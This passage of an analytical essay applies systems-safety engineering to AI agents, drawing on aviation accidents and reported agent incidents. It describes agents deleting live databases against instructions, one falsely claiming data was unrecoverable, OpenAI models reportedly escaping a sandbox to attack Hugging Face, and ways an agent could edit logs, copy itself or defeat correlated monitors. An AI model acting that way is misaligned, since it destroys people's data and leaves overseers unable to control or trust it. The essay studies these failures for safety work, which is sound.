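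Testing alone cannot easily replace that analysis. Boeing had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure would occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours. It assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions only a thousandth of the time, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this use of the first factor non-standard. Relying on that factor also offered no protection in the crashes, when a false reading activated MCAS in ordinary flight.

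For a learned component without such an argument, engineers would have to measure the failure rate directly. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in ten million hours, they would need about 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or more than 3,400 years for one aircraft. A thousand simulators could complete those hours in about three and a half years, but the result would apply only to conditions that the simulators reproduced. If the engineers retrained the component, they might have to repeat the testing.

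The National Academies offer a research agenda for learned components but no standard for certifying them. Meanwhile, engineers can limit what a learned component can do, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and certify the conventional program that enforces the limit. The original 0.6-degree cap was a limit of this kind. It was later raised, which shows why such a cap needs as much protection from casual change as the component it limits.

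### How much a second sensor would have solved

After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and act only if they agree. It also limited MCAS to one movement for each high reading and ensured that pilots could always override it (Boeing, 2019). The FAA had an independent board evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

The comparison removes much of the hazard, because both sensors would now have to read falsely high on the same flight. Some risk remains, because ice or a maintenance error could affect both. Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree also appears fairly safe. In a limited simulator session, the international reviewers saw no unsafe behaviour in high-speed turns without MCAS.

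A defender of component engineering can argue that the MAX needed an ordinary second sensor input more than a new theory of accidents. FAA guidance already held that no single failure should lead to a catastrophe, and the version of MCAS on Boeing's KC-46 tanker used two sensors.

But Boeing left out the second sensor input because its hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as severe enough to need one, and that rating relied on the mistaken assumption that pilots would react quickly. Good component engineers could have fixed MCAS easily once they knew how dangerous it was, but they could learn that only by studying the aircraft and crew together.

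MCAS was also a much easier case than an AI agent. It was a small, fixed function that engineers could inspect, and its authority was specified as a number in a document. An agent may become more powerful without any change to its permissions, because a newer model finds more ways to use them. The remedies that suit MCAS also work less well for an agent, since a second copy of the model may miss the same problems as the first, and switching an agent off halfway through a task may itself cause harm.

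## Blaming the model as the new human-error explanation

American investigators reopened an old dispute about human error when they complained that the Ethiopian report on the 737 MAX paid too little attention to human performance. An investigator can nearly always find something that the last person involved could have done differently. Accident researchers came to think that pointing this out explains very little, and the same doubt applies to reports that an AI model "went rogue".

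### Why human error stopped being an explanation

During the Second World War, American bomber pilots kept raising the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis saw that the two controls sat side by side and felt alike. Disciplining the pilots would have left the next crew with the same controls. Chapanis instead put a small wheel on the landing gear control and a flap-shaped wedge on the flap control, and the mistakes largely stopped.

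Sidney Dekker calls these two responses the *old view* and the *new view* of human error. In the old view, a system is basically safe but unreliable people disrupt it, so the remedy is to retrain or discipline them, or replace them with machines. In the new view, a mistake is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system, so investigators treat it as the starting point of their work.

Hindsight bias makes the old view tempting. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war. Those who were told how it ended judged that outcome to have been more likely than did those who were not told. Similarly, an investigator who knows that an aircraft hit a mountain can pick the one important warning out of dozens, but the crew had all of them at once and did not know which mattered.

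Dekker's remedy is to assume *local rationality*, meaning that people did what made sense to them given what they knew, what they were attending to and what they were trying to achieve. Kroll and colleagues likewise advise assuming that operators act in good faith on the information they have. An action can be locally rational and still wrong. The Tupolev's crew made a fatal choice when they descended over Überlingen, but they were following both their manual and the controller.

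When an inquiry stops too early, the nearest human can take the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The term fits the Tempe prosecution.

A model can be blamed in the same way, because it is often the last part of the system to act before the loss. Blaming it is also easy, since a model can't hire a lawyer or lose its job. But a model is somebody's product, so the blame may pass to its developer in a way that it doesn't with a pilot.

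The wording used to describe an incident can determine what gets blamed before anyone investigates. In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* described a "rogue AI agent", while Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to the production server. The first description directs attention to the agent's character, and the second to whoever gave it access.

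### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. During a freeze Lemkin had imposed on all changes, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then told him that he could not recover the data, but he did.

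Most of the coverage focused on the agent's conduct. Gil's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* carried the line that the bot went "rogue" and tried to cover its tracks, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* used the same word. The Stack's headline instead said the "vibe coding CEO" had deleted the database.

Fortune (2025) put the agent's apology in its headline. The agent had written that the deletion was "a catastrophic failure on my part" and that it had panicked. It produced this apparent confession after the event, in answer to Lemkin's questions. The explanation is plausible, but nobody can treat it as a record of what caused the deletion. The agent had also just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable, which Lemkin could check.

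SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* gave a fuller explanation from Lemkin's side. The app used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised, and the agent had direct access to it. The freeze was only an instruction, which Lemkin had repeated eleven times in capital letters, and Replit offered no way to enforce it. The agent also had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which helps explain its false claim about recovery.

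Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, gave the agent the missing documentation, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr pointed out that a planning mode would still not enforce a freeze.

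According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because if it deletes a table from the test database, publishing the app applies the same change to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the safeguard now depends on whether the user understands the warning. The clerk who approved the merging of 212 accounts could also have refused, but lacked the information needed to make that decision.

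These fixes support the new view, because the separation would have protected the data however an agent behaved. But the agent also had faults of its own. It asserted that no backup existed when it could have said it didn't know, and it acted against an instruction it had received many times. Missing documentation and a shared database made these faults more damaging.

### Amazon and the engineer's permissions

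Blame went in the opposite direction in a dispute over Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 had followed a decision by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had set Kiro to make certain changes, and it determined that it should "delete and recreate the environment".

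Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. Gizmodo covered the reply under the headline *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines do. The newspaper's text, reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also describes the access controls. Employees said Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

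Amazon argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand. The role would have given any of them the same permission to delete the environment, but Amazon did not say whether an engineer would have used it. If the *Financial Times*'s sources are right, the interruption required both the excessive permission and Kiro's use of it, so it makes little sense to call one the cause and the other a coincidence.

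"User error" is also a clear case of the old view, because it leaves out who set the permissions and why nobody noticed that they were too broad. Amazon's remedy was better than its diagnosis. It introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which changes how every engineer gets that access. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to publicly clear the tool of blame while it fixed the system in private.

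The newspaper's sources also warrant some skepticism. According to OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, one senior employee said there had been at least two outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". That is easy to say afterwards, and it would be strong evidence only if someone had raised the concern before December. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

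A month later, outages on Amazon's retail website led to a similar exchange. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes, from the *Financial Times*, an internal briefing note that listed AI-assisted changes among the features of a "trend of incidents". The note also named uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon responded that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that faulty AI-written code was not its root cause. The note is closer to the new view than either public explanation because it doesn't blame an engineer or a model.

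### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 another coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Brinsa (2026) recounts the incident in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. In an unrelated file it found an access token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data. This also deleted the backups. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation.

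OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote of "systemic failures". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the company had not realised how much access the token gave, and that it eventually recovered the data. It also warns that some details come from the agent's own account, which deserves the same caution as the confession at Replit.

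PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. Brinsa argues that written rules and access are separate layers of authority, and that access usually determines how much damage is possible. Brinsa also reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, objected in September 2026 to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, the audit trails showed that it had followed instructions. His description does not fit PocketOS, where the agent broke its instructions without exceeding its access.

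### Putting another model in the same place

The *substitution test* helps investigators of human mistakes resist the urge to blame. Neil Johnston proposed it, and the psychologist James Reason made it widely known. The investigator imagines another person in the same position, with the same training and information, and asks whether that person would probably have done the same. If so, punishing the first person will not prevent the mistake from happening again.

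This is mostly a thought experiment with people, but an investigator can carry it out with models. They could rebuild PocketOS's test environment with the same files, rules, token and credential problem, replace the real volume with a dummy, and run the original model and several others many times each. Engineers who had not heard of the accident could also be tested in the replica.

| Who deletes the volume | Where to look first |
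|---|---|
| Most models and most engineers | The misleading information and the missing safeguards |
| Most models but few engineers | A weakness common to current models, which developers should train against and deployers should expect |
| The original model much more often than the others | That model's training, and what its developer's tests had shown |
| Hardly anyone, including the original model | The safeguards that let one rare mistake destroy the data |

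The number of runs matters because a model may act differently each time. A few good results are weak evidence, as were the shuttle's safe flights before *Challenger*. An investigator needs 59 runs without a deletion to be 95 per cent confident that the true deletion rate is below 5 per cent. A model might also recognise the replica as a test and behave better than it did at PocketOS.

The three incidents are a crude substitution test. Agents from Replit, Amazon and Cursor all reportedly deleted something that people were relying on, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one product. The evidence is weak because the products may run on related models, and because the news covers agents that deleted something but not those that had the same access and stopped to ask.

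The test does not completely clear a model either. If every model on the market would have used the token, the one at PocketOS was no worse than its competitors, but a careful engineer might still have asked first. Investigators of human error face the same problem in workplaces where everyone takes the same dangerous shortcut.

Even a clear result would not show how much of the blame belongs to each cause. Suppose a model misuses a token like this in 2 per cent of such tasks and nothing stops it. Over 1,000 tasks, the company can expect 20 deletions. A model that misused the token a tenth as often would reduce that to two. Removing the token would reduce it to none, whichever model the company used, but the more careless model might then find another way to do damage.

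### Whether systems accounts excuse developers

A developer might welcome the systems view as a way to avoid blame. If every accident has many causes, a company can point to a customer's missing backups whenever its model does something alarming. But separating Replit's databases did not make the agent obey instructions or report honestly. A defect of that kind is present wherever the model is used, as with OpenAI's sycophancy update, and most deployers can't repair it.

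Local rationality also applies only in part to models. It is a good reason to reconstruct what a model had in its context before judging its action, and logs often make this easier than relying on a person's memory. But investigators have grounds for presuming that pilots mean well, since pilots usually die in the crash too. When the investigation concerns a model, it also needs to find out whether the model's aims are what its developer intended.

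The charge that blaming the model hides a defect would be strongest in a case from July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack* (Cress, 2026) quotes Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who said it looked as if OpenAI had not made a secure enough sandbox. Her criticism was fair, but the models did more than PocketOS's agent, which used a token within its reach. They found a vulnerability, escaped through it and attacked Hugging Face in search of answers to their test. An inquiry that examined only the sandbox would miss the models' propensity to act this way.

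OpenAI built both the models and the sandbox, so neither explanation clears the company of responsibility. The inquiry did continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page account in August, on the same day that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.

Leveson's investigation method, CAST, addresses the charge of dilution by having the analyst set out, for each controller, what it was responsible for, what it did, why that seemed reasonable at the time, and what should change. The analyst keeps investigating even after finding one party at fault. An analysis of the PocketOS deletion might begin like this.

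| Party | What it could control | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer of the model | Whether the model stops and asks when it lacks permission | The model broke written safety rules |
| Cursor, maker of the agent | Which commands need a person's confirmation | The agent ran a destructive command without one |
| PocketOS, the deployer | Which tokens the agent can find | A token with more power than the company realised was in a file the agent could read |
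| Railway, the cloud provider | What its interface requires before a deletion | One command removed the live data and the backups |

Each row lists something specific for one party to explain and repair, and Railway's row does not reduce Anthropic's responsibility for its own. Such a table dilutes responsibility only if readers treat the four findings as shares of a single one. The analyst can also err by leaving out a row, which is a reason to have someone other than the four companies draw up the table.

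CAST does not decide who should pay or face punishment. Those decisions depend heavily on what each party knew, and a systems account can make it harder to plead ignorance. Dobbe objects to presenting foreseeable malfunctions as a cause of "unintended harms". By April 2026 the Replit deletion had been public for nine months, so all four companies had reason to expect that a coding agent might delete live data. To avoid judging them by hindsight, an investigator should ask which warnings each had received before 24 April and how it responded.

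## What remains of alignment as a property of a model

Of the four companies involved in the PocketOS deletion, only Anthropic could have made the model itself less likely to break a written rule. The model's tendency to break such rules carries over into every product built on it. This is one reason to still judge models individually, and many of the other reasons come from the systems engineers' own theory.

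### The agent as a controller

A relief valve is part of the controlled process, whereas an operator is a controller. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts AI agents as possible controllers, along with people, teams and ordinary programs. Carlucci and colleagues likewise drew their coding agent as a controller of the company's code.

In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) separates a controller's process model from its *control algorithm*, which selects an action given what the controller believes. Suppose two agents are about to merge a shop's duplicate accounts, and both correctly believe that no backup exists. One goes ahead because the clerk has agreed, while the other first warns the clerk that the change is permanent. They have the same tools and information, so the difference must lie in their control algorithms. Much of what developers mean by alignment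 belongs there: the agent's aims, the weight it gives to instructions, and what it does when it is unsure.

Many of Leveson's examples come from aviation, where human controllers such as pilots are individually licensed and regularly rechecked. Airlines still require licences even if safety is a property of the whole system and a licence doesn't guarantee a safe flight.

An AI model can also be part of the process that people are trying to control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use Leveson's methods to sort the ways people could lose control of a system containing an AI model. In their scheme, misalignment often appears as an error in the human controller's process model. The developer may be wrong about what the reward favoured, which goal the AI model learned, or how it behaves outside tests.

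An alignment assessment is therefore feedback that corrects the developer's beliefs about the model it is controlling, and an engineer using STAMP has good reason to want it. The scheme also includes a case in which the model's aims are right and the people are mistaken, when the model recognises that obeying a command would create a hazard and refuses. A model with good aims may therefore be harder to control than one that is only obedient, and whoever designs the controls needs to know which kind the developer has trained.

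### An agent that can act on its controllers

Unlike a stuck valve, an AI agent with enough access might edit the log that its operator reads or start a copy of itself on an unmonitored machine. It might also talk a supervisor into widening its permissions. AI systems could in principle influence regulators and legislators too, either for a company or in pursuit of their own aims. As AI systems take over research work, fewer employees remain who could notice a problem and report it. Each of these changes weakens the controls that might have stopped the next, so people could lose control in stages. Barrett and colleagues add that an agent might get a genuine stop command rejected by making its sender look like an impostor.

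This possibility affects how far a company can rely on a safeguard's record. Suppose 100 routes lead to a company's live database and the company has forgotten to guard one. The guards will stop 99 per cent of random blunders, but they might stop no deliberate attempts, because an agent looking for a way in can try every route. The company can't tell which figure applies without knowing something about the agent's aims. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face found such a gap in their test environment.

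Carlucci and colleagues concede a similar point about FRAM, their method for studying ordinary work. It assumes that nobody is working against the safeguards. The method therefore suits a particular deployment only if the model is not working against them, which someone has to establish by other means.

Systems engineers can answer that people act on their controllers too. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and Uber moved its tests to a state with weaker rules. Barrett and colleagues compare the problem to that of a chief executive, who manages thousands of people with far more combined intelligence. They accept that AI may differ from a workforce in its speed, how hard it optimises, and the scale on which it could deceive. Their detailed analysis leaves out senior management, regulators, human saboteurs, and groups of agents, so it does not cover an agent's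 influence on the upper levels of the control structure, which would have to repair a failure lower down.

Their most important admission is that if people could not control a very advanced AI, in theory or in practice, then "no effective control structure could be built". They reply that the modelling might still be useful, because it could show designers that they should not build the system. Perrow reached much the same conclusion about the technologies he considered most dangerous. Preventing losses depends more on a model's alignment when the controls around it are weaker. If someone did build an uncontrollable system, preventing losses would depend largely on the system's own aims, which the developer would need to have got right while it could still correct them.

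### Copies that miss the same faults

A diagram of a control structure may show an agent that writes code, a reviewer and a monitor as three separate boxes. If all three run on one model, the diagram overstates the protection. If two checks are independent and each misses 10 per cent of faults, only 1 per cent get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the reviewer and the monitor are copies that miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing and 10 per cent still get through.

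Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for them. If each check misses a share *p* of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such a correlation. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, reports 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families. The table applies these figures to two checks that each miss 10 per cent of faults.

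| Relation between the two checks | Correlation | Faults that get past both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 41 |
| Average pair (Kohli) | 0.39 | 45 |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 58 |
| Copies with identical misses | 1 | 100 |

The middle rows are only a rough guide to code review, because these judges were doing other work and Kohli's were wrong about a third of the time. Even so, a second model from another family may let through four times as many faults as the simple multiplication predicts. Larger panels don't solve the problem, since Kohli calculates that nine judges with this correlation carry about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*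 (2026) similarly found that a panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Long before she published STAMP, Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. In an experiment she and John Knight reported in 1986, 27 programmers each wrote their own version of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran a million inputs through the 48 programs that passed an entrance test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

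Many of the agents had made the same geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different companies' agents, in different programming languages, shared this error. Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

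Changing supplier may help less as models improve, though the evidence conflicts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found instead that the strongest models' programs had the most distinctive failures. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independence would have allowed, but only 24 per cent when one model had written all five.

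### Choosing a reviewer

A model that reviews its own work has a further weakness. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer that it had produced itself.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had generated the material found 42.7 per cent of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by the strongest outside model were not clearly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from using two different models. The experiment was small, and Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model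 reviews.

Using a different model as the reviewer can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 116 programming problems. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6 to 84.5 per cent. When it reviewed drafts by Claude Opus 4.7, the share fell from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent, because it broke 13 working programs and fixed only three. A company choosing a reviewer therefore needs to know how capable the model is, as well as how much its errors overlap with the writer's.

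These results give mixed support to treating the model as the unit of judgement. They show that one model's flaw can weaken several safeguards at once, which makes it more important to assess that model well. A hidden aim could have the same effect, since a monitor that shared the worker's aim might deliberately let the worker's actions pass. But testing models separately can't show how often they miss the same faults. If the reviewer and the monitor each miss 10 per cent of faults, their separate test results would be the same whether 1 or 10 per cent got past both. To measure this, the company has to give both of them the same faults and count the ones that neither catches.

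For the most important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend including a conventional program that shares no trained component with the agent, instead of relying on additional models. Such a program can still fail together with the agent if the people who wrote it misread the specification in the same way.

### Alignment as one constraint among several

Systems engineers can accept that an agent's dispositions matter. But they would start from the losses to be prevented and work out what the model has to do to prevent them, rather than start from a general verdict on whether it is aligned. The online shop, for example, needs a model that asks before it makes an irreversible change and admits when it doesn't know whether a backup exists. Alignment then becomes a few requirements on one controller, alongside requirements on permissions, backups and staff.

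Deriving requirements from the system can distinguish between faults that a single score would treat alike. A model that flatters its users and one that sometimes hides its mistakes could show the same overall level of misaligned behaviour, but the shop should worry far more about the second. But a developer with thousands of customers can't derive requirements from each customer's system, so it has to aim for dispositions that will be useful in most of them.

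Starting from the system does not remove the need to study the model either. One constraint Carlucci and colleagues derive is that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. If they fall short, the company must strengthen them or narrow what the model is allowed to do. This constraint applies to the whole system, but checking it requires measuring the model.

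A more radical reply, that no verdict on a model survives a change of tools, permissions or users, goes too far as a general rule. It has some support from the experiments with teams of agents, in which the same model often behaved less safely in a team than alone. But if tests show that a model deceives its overseers in one setting, giving it new tools is no reason to disregard the result. Good results are harder to transfer. A thousand trials without a failure, in which the model had no way to delete anything, are little evidence of what it will do with a delete command.

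A change of setting should therefore reduce confidence in a good verdict on a model. Developers can partly measure this reduction by varying the tools, permissions and users during testing and seeing how much the results change. If the results hardly change across many such variations, the developers have some evidence that the model has a disposition that persists across settings. Such a model would still need testing in a new setting, but less of it, just as pilots who move to a new type of airliner have to qualify on it without learning to fly again.

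### Four units and the claims they support

Much of the dispute is about which thing to judge. The table compares four candidates, using the shop's agent as the example.

| Unit | Claim it can support | Evidence for the claim | What calls for new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It rarely deceives people or breaks rules, across many kinds of task | Varied tests, including some that it is unlikely to recognise as tests, and study of its internal workings | Retraining |
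| Model with its tools and instructions | This agent does not delete records without a backup | Trials of the complete agent in a replica of the shop, with misleading data and faulty tools | A new tool, instruction or permission |
| Deployment | Customers' records are not lost, or the shop can restore them in time | A hazard analysis, planted faults, timed stop drills, trial restorations and incident records | More changes per reviewer, new users or a lapsed safeguard |
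| Organisation | Someone will notice when the other claims stop being true, and will act | A named owner for each duty, response times to alerts, the age of permission exceptions and outside audits | Reorganisation, loss of staff or commercial pressure |

A claim about the model is the easiest to reuse, because one assessment can serve every customer. Most customers could not establish it themselves, since they can't examine how the developer trained the model. But it doesn't cover databases or backups, so it can't by itself support a conclusion about lost records.

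The second unit is the whole configuration that acts in the shop. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue for comparing agents by this unit, including their instructions, memory, tools and past interactions. They measured 38 models without tools, so they have yet to test the idea on complete agents. A claim about this unit no longer applies once someone changes the configuration.

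The deployment is the first unit that an engineer could properly call safe, because only the claim at that level refers to a loss. That claim can be true even if the claim about the model is false. For example, a separate program that blocks deletions when there is no backup may protect the records from a careless agent, but it may not protect them from an agent that looks for ways around it. How much the shop needs to know about the model therefore depends on how well its safeguards would withstand deliberate evasion.

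Claims about an organisation are the hardest to support, because nobody can run a company in a replica. The figures that Carlucci and colleagues want companies to track, including how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covers, are only as reliable as the people and systems that produce them. Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade an audit on who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the records. The audit's overall grade would be the lowest of the three. Even if a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit would get a zero if the auditor used the developer's model to assess the agent's own account of what it did.

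If a developer uses one of its existing models to help assess a new one, the two may share blind spots, and a reassuring result would then be weaker evidence than it seems. To check for this, the developer could train versions of the new model with known faults and compare how many its own assessor and an outside one detect.
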